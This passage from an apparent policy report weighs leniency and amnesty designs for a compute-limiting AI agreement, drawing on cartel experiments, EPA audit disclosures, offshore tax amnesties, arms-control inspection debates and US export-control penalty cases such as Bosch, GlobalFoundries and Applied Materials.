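The extension suggests that leniency will mainly attract violators with little to lose. A team that miscounted its FLOP and ended up with an ordinary model has a small k, whereas a government that secretly trained a military model may have a very large one. Evidence from American environmental law is consistent with this. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for firms that find and disclose their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the disclosed violations were typically minor, and that they more often concerned reporting and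 less often concerned emissions than those the EPA found through standard enforcement. There are other possible explanations, for instance that paperwork errors are the easiest problems to find in an internal audit.

The value of k can also fall over time. A model that was well ahead of its rivals when its owner trained it may be ordinary a year later, and the owner then loses little by confessing. If the terms stayed the same, a violator would do best to use its model while it was valuable and report it afterwards. Drafters could reduce this incentive by raising r for each month of delay, although this would also discourage some violators who had already waited from reporting.

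### Why violators should not expect another amnesty

An amnesty can influence the breaches it forgives only if violators expect it beforehand, because that expectation lowers the penalty they expect to face. Suppose the penalty is 100, the chance of detection is 30%, and violators believe there is a 50% chance that a full amnesty will come before inspectors do. Ignoring any advantage they keep from the breach, their expected penalty falls from 30 to 15, so breaches that bring a gain between 15 and 30 become worthwhile.

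The expectation also undermines ordinary leniency. A violator that can confess today for a penalty of 29 would rather wait, since it would lose only 15 on average by waiting.

An authority will find it hard to convince owners that an amnesty is the last. Some breaches will still be hidden when it ends, and another amnesty may look like the easiest way to learn about them. The promise is easier to believe if something else changes at the deadline, such as when better detection equipment arrives or the agreement raises penalties. An amnesty in the first year, for owners who missed the original registration, would also be easier to present as a one-off than one in the fifth year. But owners who expected it would have less reason to declare everything at the start.

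Authorities can forgive violations repeatedly if they take each violator's record into account. Heyes describes a model by Harrington (1988) in which an agency divides firms into two groups. Firms that passed their last inspection pay nothing if the agency catches them in a violation, but they move to the second group, where another violation brings the maximum penalty and a clean inspection can return them to the first. The chance to return gives firms in the second group a reason to comply beyond avoiding the penalty.

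Harrington wanted to explain why firms mostly complied with rules that agencies seldom enforced. In an average year, Connecticut authorities knew of about 800 violations but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. A compute agreement could copy the arrangement in Harrington's model by forgiving a state's first disclosed breach, inspecting that state more often, and restoring its normal status after several clean inspections. But firms in good standing break the rules freely in this model. That may be tolerable for routine emissions, but one illegal training run could produce a dangerous AI model.

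### Races between violators

When several parties commit a breach together, each has to worry that another will confess. Competition authorities use this worry against cartels (groups of firms that secretly fix prices) by giving the best terms to the first member that reports.

Suppose a developer and a cloud company have carried out an illegal run together. If both stay silent, each faces a 10% chance of a penalty of 100, so each expects to lose 10. If only one reports, it pays nothing and its evidence ensures that the other pays 100. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50.

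The developer does better by reporting, whatever it expects its partner to do. Reporting reduces its loss from 10 to zero if the cloud company stays silent, and from 100 to 50 if the cloud company reports. The cloud company faces the same choice. By contrast, a lone violator with a 10% chance of being detected would not confess, even under a full amnesty, if confessing meant losing an advantage worth 20.

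Partners are less certain to race to confess if they are still profiting from the breach. Suppose each gains 40 from continued secrecy and faces an expected penalty of 10. Joint silence is then worth 30 to each, so they may stay quiet as long as they trust each other. At the first sign that one might confess, the other has a strong reason to confess first.

In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) analyses how leniency destroys trust between cartel members. Reduced penalties protect a member that defects from the cartel and also make joining a cartel riskier. Spagnolo finds that an authority could do even better by rewarding the first member to report with the fines that the others pay.

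Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, point out that leniency lowers the expected cost of joining a cartel, because a member knows that it can confess later for a reduced penalty. They nevertheless find that leniency is worthwhile when an authority has limited resources, and that it should remain available after an investigation has opened.

A race to report requires partners whose interests can diverge. It could work on smugglers, cloud companies and private developers, but a government and the laboratory it controls might act as one violator. A rule that rewards only the first report also gives the other violators no reason to help inspectors. Drafters could offer smaller reductions in penalties to later reporters who add evidence, since inspectors would want to know about every chip and every copy of a model.

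### States that face no enforceable penalty

All these models assume that an authority can impose F, but no authority can reliably do this to a powerful state. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that what counts is "the political and military consequences of a violation once it has been detected" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The Spectator (1962) likewise argued that the threat of being caught deters only if reprisals make the violation unprofitable. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) still called his question the fundamental one for arms-control compliance.

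*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four possible consequences of detection. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further than that.

Restoring the balance between rivals after a breach is a weak deterrent. Suppose a state gains 50 from an illegal model, and its rival responds to detection by training an equally good one, which cancels the gain. With a 30% chance of detection, the violator still expects to gain 35. It would have no reason to confess, because confessing would only bring the rival's response sooner. To deter the breach or encourage a report, the other parties would have to impose a loss beyond cancelling the gain.

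Leniency is also difficult between states because the body administering an agreement controls only some of the consequences of confessing. Suppose a state whose breach is detected loses 40 from official penalties and 60 from lost trust and hostile reactions by rivals. The body can waive the penalties, but if rivals react to a confession as they would to detection, a state that confesses still loses 60. With a 30% chance of detection, a state that stays silent loses only 30 on average. Even a full official amnesty would therefore fail unless rival governments also agreed to treat confessions more mildly.

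### Management or enforcement

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much penalties matter to states. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They trace much non-compliance to ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time a treaty takes to change conditions within a country. They therefore argue that other parties should manage non-compliance through transparency, discussion and practical help, as the Montreal Protocol's procedure does.

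The reporting condition may leave out an important benefit. A state that cannot locate all its chips gains little from its breach and may receive help if it admits the problem. If that help is worth 10 and only states that report can get it, the highest penalty the state would accept for reporting rises from 30 to 40. In that case, a harsh response would mostly discourage states that wanted to comply.

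In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply that high compliance may just show that most treaties require little. They call an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. Deep agreements give parties more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. On this view, a good record of compliance with undemanding treaties is little evidence that states would comply with demanding ones.

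In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes make a practical case against relying on sanctions. Treaties rarely authorise sanctions, parties rarely use them even when authorised, and they often fail. A theory that makes cooperation depend on sanctions may therefore require something that states will not provide. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom can respond that sanctions are rare partly because shallow treaties do not need them. When trading nations took on deeper commitments in the 1990s, for example, they also created the World Trade Organization's binding system for settling disputes.

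The enforcement side has the better argument about training caps, which are deep commitments because they would stop leading states from building models they would otherwise build. The management side is more convincing about chip registration in the first few months, when many owners will have poor records. But a government that deliberately hid a cluster can also blame poor records, so help and mild treatment for late registration would need to come with a check on whether anyone had used the missing chips for training.

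### When inspections reveal too much

A state may stay silent even if it has given up its illegal model and faces no penalty, because it has to let inspectors in to prove its claim. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but anything more may help its enemies attack it or exploit its weaknesses. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in competition among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

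The loss from exposing military secrets can be included in the extended condition. It has the same effect as k if inspectors would learn the same secrets after a report as after detection. A state that had deleted its illegal model, but would lose 50 by opening its data centre, would not confess if the chance of detection was 30%. If it could refuse access after detection, it would have even less reason to confess.

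States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts agreements where inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else. Data centres are harder to inspect this way, since the same chips may serve civilian customers and military planners. Sharing the inspectors' findings with rival governments, as Scher and colleagues' draft requires, would increase the risk of exposing sensitive information.

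## Experiments and statistics on leniency and amnesty programmes

Researchers can test the economic models in fields where violations are common. Economists have run laboratory experiments on price-fixing cartels and studied the records of competition authorities. Others have analysed disclosures by American factories and taxpayers. In these fields, leniency leads violators to come forward, but mainly those who already fear that a partner or an inspector will expose them.

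### Cartels in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can observe every cartel that forms, but nobody knows how many real cartels stay hidden. Students play competing firms in these experiments, and the researchers pay them according to their profits.

In *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007), groups of three students set prices once. A group counted as a cartel if all its members agreed to discuss prices first, and members of a convicted cartel were fined 10% of their revenue. Compared with fines alone, leniency produced more reports and lower prices. Fewer groups formed cartels, but *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023), a review of the field, does not list that drop as statistically significant. When reporters could also collect a share of their partners' fines, more groups formed cartels than under fines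 alone. Some players apparently joined in order to betray the others.

Players who meet only once have no future cooperation to lose by reporting, so this design probably overstates the effect of leniency. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, therefore kept 52 groups of three together for at least 20 rounds. Groups that could discuss prices without penalty formed cartels in 47% of rounds. A 15% chance of detection, with a fine of 10% of that round's revenue, reduced this to 27%. With leniency added, the first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full, and the rate fell to 13%.

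None of the cartels that did form under leniency lasted more than one round. At least one member undercut the agreed price in 97% of them, and somebody reported the cartel in about 80%.

However, only 51% of the players who successfully undercut their partners also reported them. The reporting condition held for most of the others, so they would have gained by reporting. For example, a player who undercut at a price of 106 earned 6 points and risked a fine of 10.6 points. Reporting first cost 1 point, while silence cost an average of about 1.6 points even if nobody else reported. The players were students playing for an average of about €14, and a government would presumably consider the decision more carefully, but a correctly calculated discount may still attract fewer reports than the models predict.

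*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which 390 students in Stockholm and Rome played in pairs. Players could secretly report their cartel at the moment they undercut their partner, as real firms can. Each round, a cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case each member was fined 200 points, two and a half times the extra profit from one round of perfect collusion. The competitive price was 3, and the pair's most profitable price was 9.

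| Rule | Chance that a pair formed a new cartel | Cartels reported, per round | Rounds with a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72% | not possible | 96% | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 32% | 9% | 58% | 5.3 |
| Fines and leniency | 18% | 51% | 26% | 4.8 |
| Fines and rewards | 22% | 94% | 23% | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the time that cartels existed, but the average price was about the same as with no law. The cartels that still formed under leniency were more effective, charging an average of 6.7 in the first round after two players agreed a price, compared with 5.9 when cartels were legal. A compute agreement could have a similar result if leniency removed the careless and minor breaches but left the well-organised ones. The number of breaches would then be a poor measure of success, and an authority would also need to know how large the remaining illegal runs were.

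Rewards, which gave a lone reporter the whole of the partner's fine, were the only policy that clearly lowered prices. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. But as in the experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, many players seem to have formed cartels just so they could report their partners. Under a compute agreement, that kind of reward could lead to a breach that would not otherwise have happened. A developer might persuade a cloud company to host an illegal run, report it, and keep both the reward and what its researchers had learned.

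Under fines alone, players in the experiment immediately re-formed close to 40% of convicted cartels. They did so much less often under leniency, probably because a partner's betrayal destroys trust, whereas discovery by an authority does not. Hinloopen and Soetevent found no such reduction in reoffending in their groups of three, so the result may depend on players being able to report secretly.

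The option to self-report can also help sustain a conspiracy. Under fines alone, players whose partners had undercut them reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves. When players could not report, average cartel prices in the Rome sessions fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Players had apparently kept to the agreed price partly because they feared that a partner they undercut would report them out of spite. A cloud company could likewise threaten to expose an illegal run if the developer tried to back out.

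Later experiments varied the conditions. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, leniency can work even if the authority never detects a cartel by itself, because each member still fears that another will report it. Leniency works better when detection is unlikely and fines are high than when detection is likely and fines are low. Its effect is weaker when players can talk freely, as real conspirators can, than when they can only exchange proposed prices.

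These results apply less to a powerful state, which may face no enforceable fine and have no partner who could report first.

Denying leniency to whoever organises a breach can weaken the incentive to report it. When Bigoni and colleagues denied leniency to the player who had proposed the cartel, pairs formed about as many cartels as before, and prices rose. With only two players, the exclusion left one who could benefit from reporting, so there was no race to report first. A compute agreement would also remove this race if it refused leniency to a government that had ordered a training run, because the laboratory would know that only it had a reason to confess.

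### What the records of real cartels show

In 2000 Scott Hammond, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said that its leniency programme had exposed more international cartels in five years than all its search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interviews combined. But many confessions do not prove that fewer firms are breaking the law. Harrington and Chang (2009) explain in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover.

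For example, suppose there are 100 hidden cartels and an authority discovers 10% of them a year. If leniency doubles the discovery rate, 10 discoveries a year would mean that the number of cartels has halved, 20 would mean that it has not changed, and 40 would mean that it has doubled. Because the authority cannot count the hidden cartels, it cannot tell which of these has happened. The first wave of confessions under a compute amnesty would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

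Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of cartel discoveries to test whether leniency improves detection and deterrence. The United States greatly strengthened its programme in 1993, when it offered immunity to both companies and individuals. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should rise just after the reform. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller examined every American cartel indictment and information report (another type of charging document) over 20 years. The results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. The main weakness is that only one country changed its policy, with no similar country for comparison. The government was also raising penalties and enforcing the law more aggressively in roughly the same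 period, so leniency may not explain all of the effect.

Evidence on the first version of the EU's leniency programme, introduced in 1996, is less favourable. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, Steffen Brenner studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. In 2002 the EU clarified the conditions for full immunity and extended it to firms that had instigated a cartel. A study of cases decided between 2000 and 2011 found that self-reports increased after the change.

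The difference between the two versions suggests that firms want to know the terms before they confess. Scher and colleagues' draft compute agreement would let a governing council decide the response, which would create the kind of uncertainty that the 2002 reform reduced. The comparison is only suggestive, because the reform took effect in every member state at once and changed several rules together.

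Catarina Marvão examined EU cartel cases from 1996 to 2014 and found that repeat offenders received larger reductions in their fines under the leniency programme than others did, perhaps because they had learned how it worked. Juan Luis Jiménez and colleagues studied the 132 cartels that the European Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. They found that when expected fines were higher, cartel members were more likely to report, but ringleaders were less likely to. Raising penalties might therefore lead a reluctant cloud company to report an illegal training run, while making the run's organiser more determined to hide it.

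Leniency applications in Europe have fallen considerably in recent years. One possible reason is a 2014 directive that made it easier for a cartel's customers to sue for compensation. An authority can waive its own fine, but a firm that confesses may still face expensive lawsuits. In a 2023 experiment that Hinloopen and colleagues cite, damages claims discouraged players from forming cartels but made existing cartels more stable. The second effect disappeared when the law protected the whistleblower from paying damages. Similarly, an agreement that limits AI compute might get more self-reports if member states promised in advance to limit their retaliation against a state that came forward.

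### Factories that disclose pollution offences

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a firm that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which American facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. State laws that gave disclosers immunity may also have encouraged disclosure, but the evidence for this was weaker. Short and Toffel found no sign that laws keeping firms' internal audits confidential affected disclosure.

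The study may overstate the effect of inspections, because regulators do not pick facilities at random. They may inspect the ones they suspect, which probably have more violations to disclose. Even so, the result supports offering an amnesty for hidden chips while inspectors are visibly searching for them.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators inspected firms less after the firms disclosed violations, seemingly treating disclosure as a sign of good character. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved relative to similar facilities, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average.

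It is harder to say whether disclosure caused the improvement. A firm may confess because a new manager has already decided to improve compliance, in which case its record would have improved anyway. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* also found that the violations were mostly minor. A factory's good record after filing a missing form is little evidence of how a government would behave after disclosing a secret data centre.

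Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record. This suggests that inspectors should keep monitoring a state closely after it confesses to a serious breach.

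### Taxpayers with hidden accounts

Offshore bank accounts resemble undeclared chips in some ways. The authority does not know how many exist, and owners can disclose them by adding them to an official declaration.

In 2008 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began a campaign against offshore tax evasion. The government took legal action against Swiss banks, sought information from tax havens and, from 2009, offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who came forward. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Niels Johannesen, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) uses tax records to estimate that the campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Annual tax revenue rose by between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion.

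Most of these people never entered the voluntary disclosure programme. They began to report their accounts as if the accounts were new, without admitting that they had hidden them before. Tax lawyers call this a quiet disclosure. It gave the government much of the future compliance it wanted, but these people did not explain their past evasion or pay what they owed for it.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state could also disclose quietly by adding a hidden cluster to its next quarterly register. A quiet disclosure is a partial success for tax authorities because it lets them tax later income, even if past evasion goes undetected. It could be much worse for a compute agreement, because inspectors would monitor the cluster from then on but have no reason to ask about a model the state had already trained on it in secret.

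*Taxing Hidden Wealth* cannot separate the effect of leniency from that of the threat of discovery, because the government introduced both at nearly the same time. The number of quiet disclosures is also an estimate, based on how far new account reports exceeded the earlier trend. But the large number of people who disclosed outside the programme suggests that fear of discovery was the main reason people came forward, and that the programme's penalties and paperwork discouraged many evaders from joining it.

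In *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2017), Dominika Langenmayr studied the same American programme to find out whether the option to confess later encourages people to evade tax. In her theoretical model it does, because it makes evasion less risky, although the government can still gain through extra revenue and lower administrative costs. Her evidence from the 2009 programme also suggests that evasion increased. She could not observe evasion directly, so she inferred it from money held in tax havens, though people also move money there for other reasons.

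A tax authority can accept somewhat more evasion in return for more revenue, but the states in a compute agreement would get nothing comparable in return for an additional illegal training run. This strengthens the case for limiting an amnesty to breaches committed before the states announce it, so that nobody can break the rules while counting on its terms.

Disclosure can have lasting effects on those who come forward. In *Tax Evasion and Tax Avoidance* (2022), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and colleagues followed wealthy Norwegians who disclosed hidden foreign assets under an amnesty. The taxes these people paid rose by about 30% when they disclosed and stayed higher in later years, and they did not turn to legal tax avoidance instead. The study follows only people who chose to disclose, so it gives no information about those who kept their money hidden.

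### Why a compute agreement would be harder to study and to repair

Hinloopen and colleagues regard even the EU's 132 cartel cases over 25 years, about five a year, as a small number for statistical work. A compute agreement might produce fewer serious cases. Suppose its authority receives an average of four independent disclosures of illegal runs in a given period. It would receive two or fewer about 24% of the time by chance alone. If disclosures fell by half after a change in the leniency rules, officials would therefore have little basis for attributing the fall to the change. They would probably have to judge each case in detail, as arms-control inspectors do.

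If thousands of companies own clusters just above the registration threshold, an authority could study minor breaches by trying different deadlines or penalties on different groups and comparing the results. This would provide better evidence than most of the cartel studies, but only about late paperwork and small clusters. The results might not apply to a state with a military programme.

Factories and taxpayers also deal with the same authority year after year, so they can show that they have reformed, factories through later inspections and taxpayers through later returns. Declared data centres could build a similar record under continuous monitoring. A state that has disclosed one hidden site would find it harder to show that it has reformed, because clean inspections there are poor evidence that it has no others.

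Repayment is the part of these programmes that is hardest to apply to compute limits. A tax evader can pay what is owed with interest, and a factory can give up the money it saved by polluting. In the invented case, the computation above the cap took about 4.6 days. If the authority made the firm leave the same chips idle for that long, this would fully offset the excess, but the firm would still have the model.

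The cartel experiments have the same limitation. Players who reported a cartel escaped the fine but kept the profit they had just made by undercutting their partners, so their willingness to report is weak evidence that a violator would report if it had to give up its gains. If a compute agreement also let violators keep their gains, a developer might do best by finishing a prohibited training run and then reporting it.

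## How export-control and sanctions authorities treat firms that report themselves

American export controls limit who can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. Firms need a licence for many sales, and some report themselves to the government after discovering that they shipped goods without one. These cases resemble breaches of a compute agreement more closely than cartels or tax evasion do. The government restricts the goods to protect national security, and a rival country often already has them by the time a firm confesses.

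The main enforcer is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that firms need a licence to supply with goods subject to American export controls. BIS set out its current procedure for self-disclosure in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024.

### How a firm reports a breach

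The procedure depends on how serious the violation is. For minor violations, such as a filing error or records lost in a flood, a firm can send a short account and combine a quarter's violations in one report. BIS usually replies within 60 days with either a warning or a letter saying it will take no action.

A firm that finds a significant violation should notify BIS as soon as possible. The first notice can be brief. If someone could still stop goods in transit, the firm should contact BIS at once and report in writing later.

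The firm then has 180 days to submit a full account of what it shipped, who was involved and how the violation happened, with supporting documents and a signed statement that everything in the account is true. A false statement is a separate violation. BIS recommends that the firm review the previous five years of exports.

If the firm meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the date of the first notice, including violations the firm found only during its review. The date matters because a firm gets no credit for disclosing a violation if the government had already learned of it from another source and opened an inquiry. The firm also gets no credit for violations it leaves out of the account.

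This arrangement lets a firm report before it knows how much went wrong and still rewards it for a complete account. It would suit a compute agreement well. The firm in the invented case could report its run on the day it noticed the overrun, then spend several months checking its other clusters. But 180 days is a long time to leave an illegal model on a company's servers, so drafters would want the firm to secure the weights immediately. BIS can require similar interim measures when it extends a deadline.

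After a firm submits its full account, BIS investigates. It can take no action, send a warning, bring charges and try to settle them, or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

### How disclosure changes the penalty

BIS sets a starting figure for the penalty based on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious (particularly serious). It judges seriousness mainly by whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the aims of the controls. The table gives the highest starting figure for each combination, along with the amount for a $10 million sale.

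| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disclosed | Half the value of the sale ($5 million) | Half the legal maximum ($10 million) |
| Firm did not disclose | The value of the sale ($10 million) | The legal maximum ($20 million) |

The legal maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the value of the sale and a fixed sum, which was $364,992 in 2024. A firm that reports its own egregious violation therefore faces the same starting limit as one that BIS catches in an ordinary violation. BIS then raises or lowers the figure to fit the circumstances.

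The old rules were much gentler on large sales because they capped the starting penalty in non-egregious cases at $125,000 for firms that disclosed and $250,000 for those that did not. A firm that disclosed an unlicensed sale worth $100 million would have started from at most $125,000, whereas the limit is now $50 million. BIS decided that the caps were too low to deter violations. It also stopped publishing percentage discounts for specific mitigating factors, such as up to 25% for a first violation, because firms had come to see them as entitlements. This gave BIS more flexibility but made penalties somewhat harder for firms to predict, and predictability seems to have mattered to cartel members in Europe.

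The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces financial sanctions, has long used a similar table. The office asks the same two questions and roughly halves the starting penalty if a firm reports itself, but its starting figures are fixed amounts rather than upper limits. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation also reduces fines for firms that come forward.

A 50% discount is not very generous, because under the reporting condition in the economic models, a firm that cared only about the fine would accept it only if it put its chance of detection at 50% or more. However, most firms that disclose to BIS pay no fine. According to the American law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, BIS has said in general statements that nearly all past disclosures ended in a warning or a no-action letter. When a case is too serious for a warning, BIS can still impose a penalty without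 a fine. It typically issues an order barring the firm from exporting, but suspends it on condition that the firm trains its staff and improves its controls.

### Penalising a decision to stay silent

BIS also treats it as an aggravating factor when a firm uncovers a significant violation of its own and chooses not to report it. BIS announced this policy in April 2023 and wrote it into its regulations in September 2024. Previously, the firm would only have lost the discount for reporting itself. Now BIS may raise the penalty, or bring charges where it would otherwise have sent a warning. It argues that failing to report can add to the harm by preventing the government from limiting the damage.

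Suppose a firm would pay $5 million if it disclosed a violation and $10 million if BIS caught it. If BIS raised the penalty for knowingly staying silent to $15 million, disclosure would become worthwhile at a one-in-three chance of detection instead of one in two.

The threat to punish silence works only if BIS can prove what the firm knew, which gives firms a reason not to look for violations. To partly counter this, BIS can also increase a penalty if managers had good reason to know of the conduct, and it considers the quality of a firm's compliance programme. A compute agreement that punished silence would need similar rules, or developers might stop counting the FLOP they use.

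If a company buys another, finds violations from before the purchase and discloses them, BIS typically does not hold those violations against the buyer in later cases. A compute agreement could treat a new government the same way if that government disclosed a prohibited training run its predecessor had ordered. New leaders have less to lose from disclosing the run than the leaders who ordered it, and may even benefit politically at home.

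### Goods that have already left the country

Under American rules, a firm that discloses an export violation must get permission before it sells, moves, services or otherwise deals with the goods involved. This is because the rules forbid anyone who knows of a violation to continue dealing with the goods, and a firm that has disclosed one clearly knows. BIS warns that even with permission, the firm remains liable for the original violation and must still obtain any licence it needs to send the goods elsewhere.

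For example, a firm might report that it sold a chipmaking machine to a factory on the Entity List. Its engineers would still need permission to repair the machine, even though the firm had cooperated fully.

Returning goods to the United States is much simpler. The firm only has to notify BIS, and once the goods are back it can sell them again under the ordinary rules. Since 2024, people who did not make the disclosure have also been able to ask for permission to deal with the goods, which helps customers or distributors who have ended up with something another firm exported illegally.

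A compute agreement could separate the penalty from permission in the same way. An amnesty would protect the owner of a hidden cluster from punishment, but the owner would have to switch the chips off until inspectors allowed their use. To encourage owners to move chips to a monitored data centre, the agreement could let them do so after giving notice, without waiting for approval. A developer that disclosed an illegal model would need approval to run it, because otherwise the amnesty would legalise the model.

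The comparison is weaker for the return of goods, because a foreign factory that sends a machine back to the United States no longer has it, while a developer can hand over a model and keep a copy.

### Prosecutors and regulators can reach different decisions

Wilful export violations are crimes, so a firm may also have to deal with the Justice Department. Under a policy announced in March 2026, the department promises not to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct to the department, cooperates fully and promptly fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). Lawyers call a decision not to prosecute a declination.

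The policy replaced a less lenient one at the National Security Division, which handles export crimes. The division had normally offered companies that reported themselves a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges in return for commitments from the company. It explained that these offences differ from other corporate crimes because they harm or could harm national security.

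Fagell and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that the division would change its practice. The policy leaves prosecutors to judge the "nature and seriousness" of an offence, and they could consider almost any export crime too serious for leniency. Earlier cases offered little guidance, because the division had publicly resolved only four in ten years. It declined to prosecute in two of them, but the organisations involved were mostly victims of fraud by their own employees. The software company SAP, which had made several million dollars by supplying Iran, received a non-prosecution agreement.

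The division's first declination under the new policy went to a more typical company, the engineering firm Bosch. Two of its German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024, according to *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026). Bosch made the products outside the United States, but American rules covered them because its factories used equipment based on American technology. Bosch misunderstood this rule and overlooked warnings from other firms.

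Bosch reported itself while its internal investigation was still under way. It disciplined staff and added 66 people to its trade compliance organisation. The Justice Department found no wilful conduct and declined to prosecute, on condition that Bosch give up about $11.4 million in profits. BIS still imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million for 109 violations.

The Justice Department and BIS could decide separately, but the Justice Department cited BIS's penalty as one reason why prosecution was unnecessary, and part of the surrendered profit counted towards that penalty. According to Rosenbaum and colleagues, a company that discloses only to BIS generally gets no credit from prosecutors, although they can make an exception if it acted in good faith.

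Under a compute agreement, a developer might face separate penalties from its own government, the agreement's agency and several foreign governments. Even if each authority were lenient, the combined penalties could discourage the developer from confessing. The agency could avoid this by accepting a national penalty as sufficient, much as the Justice Department relied on BIS. But it would have to watch for penalties that cost the developer nothing, such as when a government fines a laboratory it owns and then returns the money through the laboratory's budget.

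### What firms have paid

The table compares Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment that received the maximum penalty the law allows, with four firms that reported themselves.

| Firm | Conduct | Disclosed | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Sent chip wafers to a Chinese firm on the Entity List | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
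| Integra Technologies | Sent transistors and related products to Russia | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Bosch | Sold sensors and software to Huawei | Yes | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Exyte | Helped supply equipment to a Chinese chipmaker | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Applied Materials | Sent chipmaking machines to a Chinese chipmaker | None mentioned by BIS | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

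For each dollar of goods, Applied Materials paid nearly 70 times as much in penalties as GlobalFoundries. Disclosure can explain only a small part of this difference. Under BIS's penalty table, disclosing halves the starting limit on the penalty, and treating a case as egregious doubles it for large sales. Together these account for a fourfold difference, which happens to match the gap between Bosch and Applied Materials. The rest of the difference between Applied Materials and GlobalFoundries comes from BIS's judgement of each case.

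The two companies' conduct was also very different. GlobalFoundries knew that it needed a licence to supply the Chinese firm, but BIS (2024) traced the 74 shipments to a data-entry error that kept the firm out of GlobalFoundries' screening system. Applied Materials had a much clearer warning, a letter that BIS sent it in September 2020 about its sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker (Wiggin and Dana, *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*). According to BIS (2026), the company then shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and on to China without a licence, and the violations continued into 2022. A firm that had disclosed this conduct might still have paid a large penalty.

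Penalties also varied widely among the four firms that came forward, from 3% to 53% of the value of their goods. Integra's effective penalty was lower than the table shows. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Hit with $3.3 Million Penalty* reports that BIS suspended $1.5 million of the penalty because the company had limited means.

The four firms in the table also paid far more than a typical firm that comes forward, since BIS closes most disclosed cases without a fine. Firms choose whether to disclose, and one that made an honest mistake has less to fear from an investigation than one that planned its violation. Disclosed cases would therefore probably bring lower penalties even if BIS gave no credit for disclosure. BIS's largest penalty, the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023, is no better as a comparison, because its size reflects the scale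 of the sales as well as how the case came to light.

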